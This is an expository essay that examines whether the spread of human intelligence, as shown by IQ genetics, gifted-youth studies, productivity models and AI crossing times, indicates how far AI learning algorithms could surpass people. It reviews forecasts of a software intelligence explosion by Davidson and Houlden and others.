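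Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) also objects that nobody knows what an IQ of 1,000 means. IQ ranks people against each other. Among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, the highest scorer would be expected to be 6.7 SDs above the mean, with an IQ of about 200. No test could define a higher score by comparing people, because there would be nobody to compare. Hsu accepts that the IQ scale may have no meaning so far out, but maintains that a person at that level would be far more able than anyone to date. The article also mocks the idea that genes are knobs that one can simply turn up to the maximum.

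### Evidence from plants and animals

Breeders have taken many traits well beyond their original range. In the longest experiment Hsu cites, which began in the 1890s, breeders have selected maize for high or low oil content over more than 100 generations. The high-oil and low-oil strains now differ by about 32 standard deviations of the original population. According to the geneticist James Crow, whom Hsu quotes, the high-oil strain was still improving and showed no sign of running out of useful variation.

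This is the best evidence that small genetic effects can keep adding up far beyond the normal range. But the 32 SDs include change in both directions, so the high-oil strain is less than 32 SDs above the starting point. New mutations over 100 generations may also have contributed to the gains. In addition, selection removes unworkable combinations in each generation, because plants that can't grow or reproduce leave no seed. Someone who combined thousands of variants at once, using effects estimated in ordinary people, would have no such check.

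In another example, wild chickens lay about one egg a month, according to Hsu, and farm hens lay almost one a day. Regular feeding and artificial light account for some of this roughly thirtyfold increase. A hen needs about a day to form an egg, so additive gains from selection stop near one egg a day unless that process speeds up.

Dairy farmers choose breeding bulls with the same kind of additive model that Hsu applies to people, and according to a review he quotes, progress is expected to continue for many generations. Prediction is easier in cattle because they are so inbred. Selecting for milk alone also lowered the fertility of Holstein cows for decades as their yields rose.

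Oil, eggs and milk are quantities of something that an organism already makes. Intelligence might behave in the same way if it depends on having more or faster neurons, but it might not if it depends on many parts of the brain working well together, because improving each part separately could upset the balance between them. Nobody has bred animals for learning ability on anything like the scale of the maize experiment, so there is little direct evidence.

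### Implications for better learning algorithms

If people differ in learning ability mainly because of faults, a brain with no harmful mutations would probably outperform everyone's, since even people like von Neumann carry some. Such a brain would show how well the existing human design can work, but not whether another design could learn faster. Engineers could not improve a computer program in the same way, because it has no inherited mutations to remove.

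If Hsu is right that thousands of variants act as small adjustments in either direction, the ordinary brain is far from its best settings. Some of these settings might affect how the brain learns, for example by changing how readily synapses strengthen, and engineers could perhaps copy them in software. Others would make neurons larger, faster or more numerous, and copying those would require better hardware. Genetic studies have not separated these two kinds of setting, so we could not use even a reliable estimate of 13.5 SDs to work out how much faster a program could learn on the same hardware.

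Only a person with a new learning mechanism would be direct evidence of a better algorithm. The recombination argument makes a complex new mechanism very unlikely, though it allows for a simple change to an existing one. Yudkowsky still expects minds far more capable than any human. He thinks that because all people share one design, the best of them can't show how well a different design would perform. This is a good reason not to treat von Neumann as an upper limit, but it also makes the gap between him and everyone else weak evidence of how much better another design could be.

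## Whether exceptional ability produces exceptional results

Yudkowsky's argument about the shuffling of genes comes from his reply to François Chollet, the engineer who created Keras, a tool for building neural networks. In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), Chollet argued against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would build a better one, which would build a better one still, until machines far surpassed people. He used the differences between people as evidence, because he thought exceptional human brains produce surprisingly ordinary results. If so, a machine with a better learning algorithm might not achieve much more than people do.

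### Chollet's argument

Chollet argued that if people were limited by their brains, those with extremely high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and "would take over the world". He saw no sign of this. He cited the gifted children whom psychologist Lewis Terman began following in the 1920s, some of whom became policemen, typists and filing clerks. He knew of no evidence that a scientist with an IQ of 170 is more likely to make a great discovery than one with an IQ of 130. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reportedly scored 124, and the physicist Richard Feynman 126.

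Chollet thought that circumstances and culture set the limit on what a gifted person can achieve. A person of great potential who lived 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Children who grow up in the wild do not develop normal human intelligence. Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. The website Mind Matters (2018) agreed with much of his essay and drew attention to two of his factors, the body and the surrounding culture.

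Better learning algorithms could exist even if all of this were true, but they would be less useful, because a faster learner would soon learn all it could from its surroundings.

### Feynman's and Watson's scores

Both scores are weak evidence. Feynman's 125 comes from a school test reported in James Gleick's biography of him, and Watson's score appears to come from his own memories of childhood tests. Feynman was among the top five scorers in the 1939 Putnam mathematics competition, so the school test may not have measured what was unusual about him.

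According to Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, Terman's team tested Luis Alvarez and William Shockley as children and turned both away because they scored too low on a largely verbal IQ test. Both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Lubinski and Benbow think a test of mathematical reasoning would have identified them. Erik Hoel points out in The Intrinsic Perspective's *IQ discourse is increasingly unhinged* that there is no good evidence that Feynman or Einstein had an extraordinarily high IQ.

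Even if Feynman's and Watson's scores in the 120s are accurate, they don't show that higher scores are useless. If IQ follows a bell curve, about 8 percent of people score between 120 and 135, and about 0.003 percent score above 160, so the first group is roughly 2,600 times as large. Suppose people in the higher group were 100 times as likely to make a great discovery as people in the lower group. The lower group would still produce 26 discoverers for every one in the higher group, and a list of famous scientists would include many with scores like Feynman's and Watson's.

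Children with exceptional IQ scores also tend to score closer to average as adults. If early scores correlate at 0.5 with adult ones, children who score 160 will average 130 as adults. Gwern's *Genius Revisited Revisited* makes this point about Hunter College Elementary School in New York, which selected very young children with high IQs. Its pupils mostly became well-educated and prosperous, but none achieved anything on the scale of a Nobel Prize. Gwern adds that the sample was small, so the school might not have produced a laureate even if its pupils had all kept their high scores as adults.

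### Yudkowsky's reply

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Yudkowsky quotes, answered Chollet's claim about high achievers by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. In his own reply, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky argues that the best human, however impressive, sets no upper limit for other kinds of mind, because humans occupy only "one tiny little dot" in the range of possible minds. He notes that Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as other people's or 10,000 times as fast. By Chollet's reasoning, someone could conclude that no human will walk on the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

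Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Human masters learn from older masters and from centuries of recorded games, and he thinks that not even von Neumann could have worked out the game alone and then beaten the best professionals. The original AlphaGo also began with many human games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and became far stronger than any human, which showed that the best human player was not the limit.

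AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence about learning efficiency. DeepMind, which built it, reported that the program played 4.9 million games in those three days, hundreds of times as many as a professional plays in a career. (The *Brain efficiency* essay's estimate of 40,000 games for its successor, AlphaZero, therefore looks far too low.) The result shows that a machine can pass the human limit with a great deal of data and computing power, but not that a program could learn more than a person from the same number of games.

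Chollet had a more general reason to doubt that machines could become much better learners. A result in computer science called the no-free-lunch theorem states that, averaged over all possible problems, no method does better than random guessing. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains patterns, and that some methods find more of them than others. He used a simple rule for predicting a coin that may be biased:

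chance of heads next = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (total flips so far + 2)

Suppose the first twelve flips are heads, tails, tails, repeated four times. The rule gives a 5 ÷ 14, or 36 percent, chance of heads next. Someone who has noticed the repetition is almost certain of heads. Both predictions use the same twelve flips, so the difference comes entirely from the method. The theorem rules out an advantage for the second method only if repetitions are no more likely to continue than to stop, and in the real world they usually continue.

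### What the reply costs the headroom argument

Yudkowsky's reply makes it harder to argue from human differences in either direction, because the best human doesn't show where the limit for other designs lies. Earlier sections put very rare learners at roughly 3 times the average speed. If a program could copy their advantage, an ordinary brain has about half an order of magnitude of room for improvement, and Yudkowsky's reply doesn't change that. But it does remove any reason to extend the human trend to a factor of 100 or 1,000, so a claim of gains that large needs different evidence. Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees is one candidate, but a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so the comparison mixes the effects of better design and more hardware.

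The two men also disagreed about whether individual minds matter much compared with civilization. Chollet expected any superhuman AI to come from countless people working over a long time. Yudkowsky answered with a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with help from four chess masters. A group's ability evidently does not grow in proportion to its size, perhaps because people share their thoughts so slowly. But Kasparov had spent decades learning what other players had discovered, which is the kind of help from culture that Chollet had in mind.

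On his blog, the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between them. He agreed with Chollet that people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone, and mentioned William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 and spent much of his adult life in minor clerical jobs. Sidis is famous because his life was disappointing, so he is no more typical of exceptionally able people than von Neumann.

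Barak disagreed with Chollet's claim that science progresses at a steady, linear pace. He thinks it accelerates, because scientists use new discoveries to build better tools, as when quantum physics led to better computers. He added that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough, which is an argument for more hardware. But he doubted that progress would come from simulating people, whether average or brilliant, and expected it to come from better tools and understanding. Yudkowsky accepted more of Chollet's description of recent science than Barak did, but he blamed bureaucracy rather than any natural limit.

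### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

Most tests are too easy to show whether ability still matters at the top, because the best students all score near the maximum. Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, avoided this problem by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a college admissions exam meant for students four or five years older. In 1971 he founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which has followed more than 5,000 people. Lubinski and Benbow, who later directed it, note that the top 1 percent of IQs run from about 137 to beyond 200, more than a third of the entire range.

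In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 people from the top 1 percent into quarters by their combined SAT scores at 13. More than 25 years later, the top quarter were more likely than the bottom quarter to have doctorates, patents, scientific publications and incomes in the top 5 percent. An earlier analysis used mathematics scores alone, which averaged 455 in the bottom quarter and 620 in the top quarter. The top quarter again did better, and the difference was especially clear for tenure at a top-50 American university.

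Stanley's team recruited groups with different cutoffs, and the more selective groups earned doctorates at higher rates. By age 33, about 25 percent of those selected as the top 1 in 100 had a doctorate, counting medical and law degrees, compared with just over 30 percent of the top 1 in 200 and more than 50 percent of the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical ability. About 1 percent of Americans have such a degree. Chollet therefore seems to have been wrong that extra ability stops mattering above an IQ of about 130.

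He was closer to the truth about proportion. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later* reports that 4.1 percent of people in two groups from the top 1 percent had tenure at a major research university. Among the top 1 in 10,000, the share with tenure at a research-intensive university was 7.5 percent in SMPY and 4.3 percent in a similar program at Duke University. The people in these more selective groups were 100 times as rare, but only between 1 and 2 times as likely to get such a job. They were also about ten years younger when researchers checked, so the ratio at the same age is probably somewhat higher.

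Training and interests mattered a great deal too. SMPY also followed students who had reached leading American graduate programs in science, mathematics or engineering by their early to mid-twenties. By their mid-thirties, 26.6 percent of them held a patent, compared with 19 percent of those who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics at age 12.

Powerful people may also be unusually able, contrary to Chollet's view. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* found that about half of American leaders had attended universities whose average test scores were in the top 1 percent. The share ranged from 20.6 percent among House members to 90.1 percent among academics at the Davos summit. But such universities also provide contacts and prestige, so attending one is a poor measure of ability.

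### A rough learning rate from summer classes

According to Lubinski and Benbow, students in the top 1 in 200 by ability can complete a year-long high school course in three weeks in SMPY's summer classes, and those in the top 1 in 10,000 can cover at least twice as much in that time.

Three weeks instead of a school year sounds like a twelvefold difference, but the summer students study all day. Suppose they work six hours a day for fifteen days, while an ordinary course has 180 lessons of 45 minutes:

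summer course: 15 × 6 = 90 hours

school course: 180 × 0.75 = 135 hours

On these assumptions, the top 1 in 200 learn about 1.5 times as fast as an ordinary class, and the top 1 in 10,000 at least 3 times as fast. These figures are close to the estimates from tutoring software and word lists, but they are still rough because ordinary classes often wait for their slowest students, homework adds hours, and children with very high scores may already know part of the course.

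### Limits of the study

Those classes are also the biggest weakness in SMPY's evidence about achievement, because Stanley tried to help gifted children as well as study them. Nature (2016) quotes Benbow, his former protégée, as saying he was interested in how to "boost the chance" that such children would reach their potential. His team experimented with fast-paced courses, individual mentors and early college entry.

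Stanley sent the children their scores, which they and their parents could use to ask schools for special treatment. In one group, 95 percent took some form of accelerated education. On The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel objects that children with higher scores probably received more of this help, either because they impressed the researchers or because their parents pushed harder. If the top quarter also had the best teaching, we can't tell from its later success how much ability alone contributed. SMPY's researchers found that students with richer advanced courses later published more papers and earned more patents than equally able students without them.

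*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* grouped 1,586 people from the top 1 percent of ability by their highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate). Within each group, those with higher SAT scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication. Unequal access to degrees therefore can't explain the whole link, though people with the same degree may still have had very different teachers and parents.

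Hoel goes too far in suggesting that the difference between a high IQ and an extremely high one has no real consequences. The extra teaching that children received makes the effect of ability hard to measure, but that does not mean the effect is zero. To separate the effect of teaching from that of ability, researchers would have to offer the extra teaching at random among children with the same scores.

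### Why output exaggerates differences in learning

Even a perfect measure of achievement would be a misleading measure of learning rate. Shockley, whom Terman's team had rejected, explained one reason in 1957, after he had counted the papers and patents of researchers at Bell Laboratories and elsewhere. Most had produced little and a few had produced an enormous amount. An ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, describes the model he proposed. To publish a paper, a scientist has to:

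1. think of a good problem
2. work on it effectively
3. recognize a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write it up
5. write adequately
6. learn from criticism
7. submit the paper to a journal
8. persist with any changes the journal wants.

If a researcher clears each hurdle with a certain probability, the rate of publication is proportional to all eight multiplied together:

output ∝ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₈

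Someone who is 50 percent better than a colleague at each of the eight steps produces 1.5⁸ ≈ 26 times as many papers. A tenfold difference in output requires an advantage of only 33 percent at each step, and a hundredfold difference requires 78 percent.

Such a researcher need not be very rare either. Suppose the eight skills are unrelated, each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and one person in six is at least 50 percent better than the typical researcher at any given step. Then about one person in 320 will produce at least 26 times the typical output. Most of these people will be outstanding at some steps and fairly good at the rest. They will be more common if people who are good at one step tend to be good at the others.

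A fast learner might be better at choosing problems and recognizing results, but the last two hurdles mainly require determination. If learning 3 times as fast tripled a scientist's success at one hurdle and changed nothing else, the scientist's output would only triple. Other qualities would have to account for the rest of a 26-fold gap, a factor of nearly 9.

Small improvements at every step can bring large gains until each step is nearly perfect, as in long procedures such as the Army's missile task. An engineer who made an AI scientist slightly better at all eight steps might greatly raise its output, but a 26-fold gain in papers would not mean that the system learned 26 times as fast. Shockley did not measure the eight skills. He chose the model because it produces a distribution of the right shape, but other explanations produce a similar one.

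### Does performance follow a power law?

When many independent factors multiply, the logarithm of the result follows a bell curve, and statisticians call the distribution log-normal. Some researchers think that top performance is even more unequal and follows a power law, also called a Pareto distribution:

share of people with output above x ∝ 1 ÷ x^α

Under a power law, each doubling of x reduces the share of people who reach it by the same factor. With α = 1, for example, half as many people reach 200 papers as reach 100, and a quarter as many reach 400. Under a log-normal distribution, each doubling reduces the share by a larger factor than the one before, so extreme performers are rarer.

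The two distributions are hard to tell apart because they differ most at the top, where there are few people to count. Zener (1970), who had earlier developed a theory to explain Shockley's publication data, found that a Pareto distribution fits the upper end of incomes very well. In 2012 the management researchers Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis examined 198 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and concluded that a power law usually described their performance better than a bell curve. Paul Sackett and his colleagues objected that O'Boyle and Aguinis had mostly counted rare successes, such as awards and articles in leading journals. Most people have none of these, so the counts would be highly unequal even if performance followed a bell curve.

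80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) reviews research from several fields and concludes that differences in productivity are important but often exaggerated. A commonly quoted figure is that the top 1 percent of startup founders own 80 percent of the total value of founders' shares. On average, each of them would own about 400 times as much as each of the other founders. Nobody has found people who learn 400 times as fast as their colleagues, so most of that gap must come from something other than learning speed.

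### Luck and cumulative advantage

In science, the first person to solve a problem usually gets nearly all the credit, so small differences between researchers can lead to large differences in recognition. If two equally careful mathematicians work on the same problem and one finishes in ten months and the other in eleven, a 10 percent difference in speed or a month of illness can determine which of them becomes famous.

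Early success also attracts money, students and attention, which lead to more success. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. Several readers of the blog post about Shockley's model suggested this effect as an alternative explanation. The blogger conceded that they might be right but hoped they were wrong, since a scientist can work on the model's eight hurdles but can't do much about a lack of early luck.

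This process can create large inequalities without any difference in ability. For example, two equally good scientists start with one grant each. Every new grant goes to one of them at random, with chances in proportion to the grants they already hold. After many rounds, each scientist's share of the total is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Half the time, one ends up with at least three times as many grants as the other, and one time in five with at least nine times as many.

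In 2018, Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt found a similar effect in real careers. They compared young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won an early grant with others who had narrowly missed it. Reviewers had given the two groups almost identical scores, but over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much research funding, partly because those who missed out applied less often for later grants.

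## Converting human differences into units of AI progress

Papers, patents and grants are poor units for comparing people with machines, because they depend on much besides ability. Forecasters have instead tried using the number of years AI took to get from a beginner's level at some task to a champion's. They have also tried training efficiency, meaning how much extra computing power would bring the same gain as copying whatever separates the most able people from everyone else.

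### Decades for board games

Chess has the best records, because the Elo system rates people and programs on similar scales. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a human beginner rates about 800, and Magnus Carlsen holds the human record of 2882. The first complete chess program, from 1957, probably played at about 800. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove it was the stronger player overall. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above any human rating before or since. Programs therefore took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human rating, but the starting date is uncertain. It comes from an unsourced diagram, and another diagram puts a machine above 1000 by about 1950.

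AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance in Go. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs had passed human beginners by 1987 and overtook the best players in 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives a similar history for a strategy video game. AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition, according to AI Impacts (2020).

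| Task | Range of ability | Time AI took |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
| Checkers | Good amateur to world class | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| Recognizing images | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |
| Jeopardy! (a television quiz) | Weaker champion to better than the best | 2 or 3 years |

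Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year until the best reached 2902. They then gained about 47 points a year, with the best reaching 3558 by 2020. The two rating lists aren't strictly comparable, but these figures show no sign that progress slowed near the best human's level.

Much of the progress in chess came from faster computers. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, estimated that a chess program gains 30 to 60 points each time its hardware doubles in speed. If speed doubled every two years, 49 years would bring about 25 doublings:

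gain from hardware ≈ 25 × 30 to 25 × 60 = 750 to 1,500 points

That is between a third and 70 percent of the 2,100 points separating the 1957 program from Rybka, so better algorithms could account for at most the rest.

### Alexander's attempts to explain the slow crossing

Scott Alexander had once used Go as an example of a fast crossing. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, four games to one. Alexander changed his mind after seeing Grace's longer records. In his 2017 essay on Slate Star Codex, he tried to reconcile them with the intuition that Einstein and an average person are almost the same kind of machine. He considered three explanations besides Grace's idea that harmful mutations widen the range of human ability.

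Alexander's first explanation was that brains did not evolve for tasks like chess. He compared them to a powerful gaming computer locked so that it runs only Minecraft. A calculator built out of Minecraft blocks would manage only a couple of sums a second, however fast the computer was. Perhaps most people play chess in a similarly roundabout way, while a master has found a way to use more of the brain's power. The range of chess ability would then be wide even if all brains were equally powerful. Alexander thought self-driving cars counted against this explanation. Brains did evolve to recognize objects and steer around them, yet in 2017 the cars seemed to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

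Alexander also considered that a computer may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A self-driving car has quick reflexes and never gets lost, but it may handle ice or animals on the road badly. Its average ability could stay within the human range for years while its separate abilities were far above or below it. He still found it surprising that the averages fell in the human range so often.

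One of his readers replied that people compare humans with computers only on tasks where both have a chance, which rules out tasks like compiling spreadsheets. The comparison therefore omits tasks where computers crossed the human range in a month or have not begun to cross it.

Another reader explained the slow improvement by noting that old chess programs examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further takes roughly 35 times as much work, or five doublings of speed. If speed doubles every two years, each extra move takes a decade. Good programs skip most of the useless sequences, but the work still grows exponentially with depth. An inefficient algorithm on exponentially faster hardware therefore improves slowly and steadily, whether the range of human ability is wide or narrow.

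Alexander ended up favoring his third explanation, which he illustrated with "Zoological IQ": humans are far beyond other animals and also differ enormously from one another. He worried that if evolution went so far beyond chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence might be easy to increase once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb becomes more powerful with more hydrogen. He admitted that chess engines and self-driving cars had not followed this pattern. Even if he is right, the extra "hydrogen" could be neurons or computing power, which would not count as algorithmic headroom.

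### Faster crossings in mathematics and programming

Language models have crossed the range of human ability much faster on some tasks. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. A doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like the subject solved about 40 percent of them, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90 percent. Google's Minerva reached 50 percent in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95 percent in September 2024. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored at gold-medal level on that year's Olympiad problems.

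AI improved even faster at programming contests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a rating of 808 on the contest site Codeforces, better than 11 percent of contestants. It reported a rating of 2724 for o3, announced that December, which was better than 99.8 percent. Codeforces uses a scale similar to Elo, so AI gained almost as many points in seven months as chess programs had gained in 49 years. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, one more than the best human team.

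AI has been less successful at judging research. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, compared with about 77 percent for researchers and 50 percent for guessing. It was right 69 percent of the time when the two proposals answered different questions, but there were only 74 such pairs, so the margin of error is about 11 points either way.

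AI took 49 years to cross the human range in chess and seven months to cross most of it in contest programming. These times differ by a factor of about 80, so crossing time can't measure how wide the human range is. It depends on how much money and hardware companies had, and on whether they had already found a suitable method.

### Why crossing times don't measure learning rate

Crossing times also compare competence, which depends partly on practice. A grandmaster plays better than a beginner partly because of thousands of hours of practice, so a program that passes from one level to the other has covered the effects of that practice as well as any difference between brains. A reader of Grace's 2015 post explained this with language models. If developers train a general model and then train a copy of it further on British history, the copy will do much better on history questions. The gap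 might be as large as the gain from 20 years of AI progress, even though both models have the same general ability. The reader suggested that researchers studying general ability should compare systems that have had no special training for the task.

A program may also surpass the best human while learning much more slowly, as AlphaGo Zero did, and language models are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Measuring learning rate requires holding the amount of experience fixed. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN learned to play Atari video games from about 38 days of play per game. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues reported that their program EfficientZero reached similar scores after two hours of play, roughly as long as the human testers had practiced. This is a gain of about 500 times in six years, or 2.7 orders of magnitude, although EfficientZero did more computation for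 each hour of play. DQN learned far more slowly than people do, so the gain is weak evidence of how far a learner could surpass them.

### Seven gains beyond human learning

Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate that distance directly in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. They measure progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. A method that makes training ten times as efficient raises effective compute by one order of magnitude. The effective compute behind leading AI systems had recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat one order of magnitude as one year of AI progress. Their factor of 3 to 10 for human differences therefore corresponds to about 6 to 12 months of progress.

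They first estimated how much computation a person uses to learn. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and a person learns for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, a lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations. They supposed that the first AI able to automate AI research would take 10²⁸ operations to train, which would make its training 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the efficiency gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. They then listed seven ways in which software could improve on human learning.

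| Source of gain | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data for a learner as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better material | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Differences between people | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
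| Direct communication between AI systems | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| **Total** | | **4 to 14** |
| **Total without differences between people** | | **3.5 to 13** |

The largest entry comes from a rule for training language models, which is to use about 20 pieces of text for every adjustable number in the network. By that rule, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would need 2 × 10¹⁵ data points, but a person who takes in one a second gets only about 10⁹ in 30 years. If the rule applies to brains, a smaller network with more data could reach the same performance with much less computation, but Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that it may not apply.

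The brain's physical constraints include slow signals and an inability to use one set of connection strengths in several places at once, which artificial networks can do. Synapses also seem to adjust only to nearby activity, while a computer can adjust every connection in a network according to its effect on the final error.

Davidson and Houlden thought 14 orders of magnitude was extremely high and suspected that some gains overlapped, so they capped the range at 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders needed to match human learning gave a total of 6 to 16. Without human differences, the total would be 5.5 to 16. The top would stay the same because the uncapped sum would be 13, still above the cap of 10. The middle of the range would fall from 11 to 10.75, or by about three months of progress.

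That change of half an order of magnitude would hardly affect their forecast, which gives a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would bring more than three years of progress within one year, and a 20 percent chance of more than ten years. When Davidson raised the cap from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude in response to a reader, the chance of more than three years barely changed and the chance of more than ten years rose by about 10 percentage points.

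Human differences are a larger share of the total if the data stay fixed, as in the definition of algorithmic headroom. The first three rows then drop out because they involve more or better data, and communication between systems drops out because it improves teams rather than individual learners. The remaining three rows add up to 1.5 to 4.5 orders of magnitude, or 1 to 3.5 without human differences, which would make up a third of the 1.5.

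### How 100 IQ points became a factor of 10

The factor of 3 to 10 rests on the claim that someone with all the best mutations might gain more than 100 IQ points, an extrapolation with serious problems of its own. To turn IQ into efficiency, Davidson and Houlden used a rough estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning is worth about 30 points:

2^(100 ÷ 30) ≈ 10

By the same rule, the lower bound of 3 corresponds to about 48 points. A person who scores 160 is 60 points above average, which corresponds to two doublings, or a factor of 4. Extrapolations from word lists, Army tasks and tutoring software suggest a similar advantage for such people, roughly a factor of 3, but those studies counted attempts, exercises or hours, not computation.

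Grace derived a similar exchange rate from brain size in 2015. The SD of brain size is about 10 percent of the average, so a brain twice the average size would be about 7 SDs above average on a logarithmic scale. She took the correlation between brain size and intelligence to be about 1/3 and concluded that doubling a brain's size would add roughly 2 SDs of intelligence, or 30 IQ points.

The result depends heavily on the correlation between brain size and IQ. With the 0.24 that Pietschnig's team found, doubling brain size adds 25 points, so 100 points correspond to four doublings, or a factor of 16. With the 0.19 from Nave's study, the factor is 32, and with 0.40 it is only about 5. The estimated gain is larger when brain size matters less, because the conversion measures how much extra hardware would produce the same test score, and a weaker effect means more hardware is needed. If brain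 size had no effect at all, the factor would be infinite, but this wouldn't show that algorithms could improve without limit.

### Double counting and guesswork

Multiplying seven factors assumes that each gain helps just as much when combined with the others. If a student needs ten repetitions to learn a word, clearer material alone might cut that to three, and so might a better memory alone. Multiplying the two gains predicts 0.9 repetitions, but the student has to see the word at least once.

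The human entry is especially likely to overlap with the others. A gifted person may learn quickly because their synapses follow a better rule, which Davidson and Houlden also count under fundamental improvements. Someone who spends more of each hour on the right problems benefits from relevant material, which is another entry in the list. An advantage from having fewer harmful mutations doesn't belong in the list, because software has no mutations.

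A critic asked Davidson and Houlden why they estimated the gain from fundamental improvements at 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, since known physical laws hardly restrict the figure. Davidson agreed that this estimate, which covered all other possible improvements, was especially ungrounded. He had asked various people to guess and had others review the guesses. He also accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in his simulation, but thought a list of plausible gains was still informative. The critic worried that a 40-page paper with simulations would make readers think there was far more evidence than there was.

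Davidson and Houlden had argued for the cap partly by noting that the largest well-measured gain in training efficiency was about two orders of magnitude, for matching the early language model GPT-2. Another reader pointed out that this figure measures how much developers can reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability. That reduction is limited because a useful system can't be trained with almost no computation. The relevant limit is how much more capable a system could become with the same computation. Davidson agreed that the GPT-2 figure therefore gave less reason to doubt a large upper bound.

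A third reader objected to measuring all software progress with a single number. Running twice as fast, learning from half the data and having better judgment are different achievements, and improving one may not improve the others. The objection applies especially to human differences, because an IQ score doesn't show which of these advantages a clever person has.

### Human differences in the research feedback loop

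The human entry in the list barely matters, but differences between people have more effect on another part of Davidson and Houlden's forecast. The forecast depends heavily on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

They started from a measured value of 1.4 for image-recognition software. Better software also makes AI researchers more capable, so they multiplied by a further factor for that. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, and they chose 2. After several other adjustments, their median value for r was 1.2:

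1.4 × 2 × 1.45 × 0.75 × 9/16 ≈ 1.7, less 30 percent ≈ 1.2

Without the studies of human productivity, the factor of 2 becomes 1.7, and the same steps give an r of about 1.0, the boundary above which progress accelerates. Assuming a spread of a factor of 3 in either direction, the chance of acceleration falls from about 58 to 51 percent. The change is modest, but it depends on measures of human output, which can exaggerate differences in ability.

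### The gap between median and top researchers

Other forecasters use human differences to define superhuman ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, imagined an AI as far above a company's best researcher as twice the distance between that researcher and the median one. They measured distance on a logarithmic scale, so if the best researcher is k times as good as the median:

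superintelligent researcher = k² times the best researcher

They estimated that human researchers without AI help would need 19 years to get from an AI equal to the best researcher to one at this level. Their 80 percent range was 2.3 to 380 years, and they said the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

Their later work with the AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), keeps the definition and also uses the gap to project AI's research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 SDs above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Each SD therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5, and the model applies the same rule to AI. An AI nine SDs above the median would have about 45 times the median taste, though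 the full model lowers such figures somewhat as AI approaches an assumed limit.

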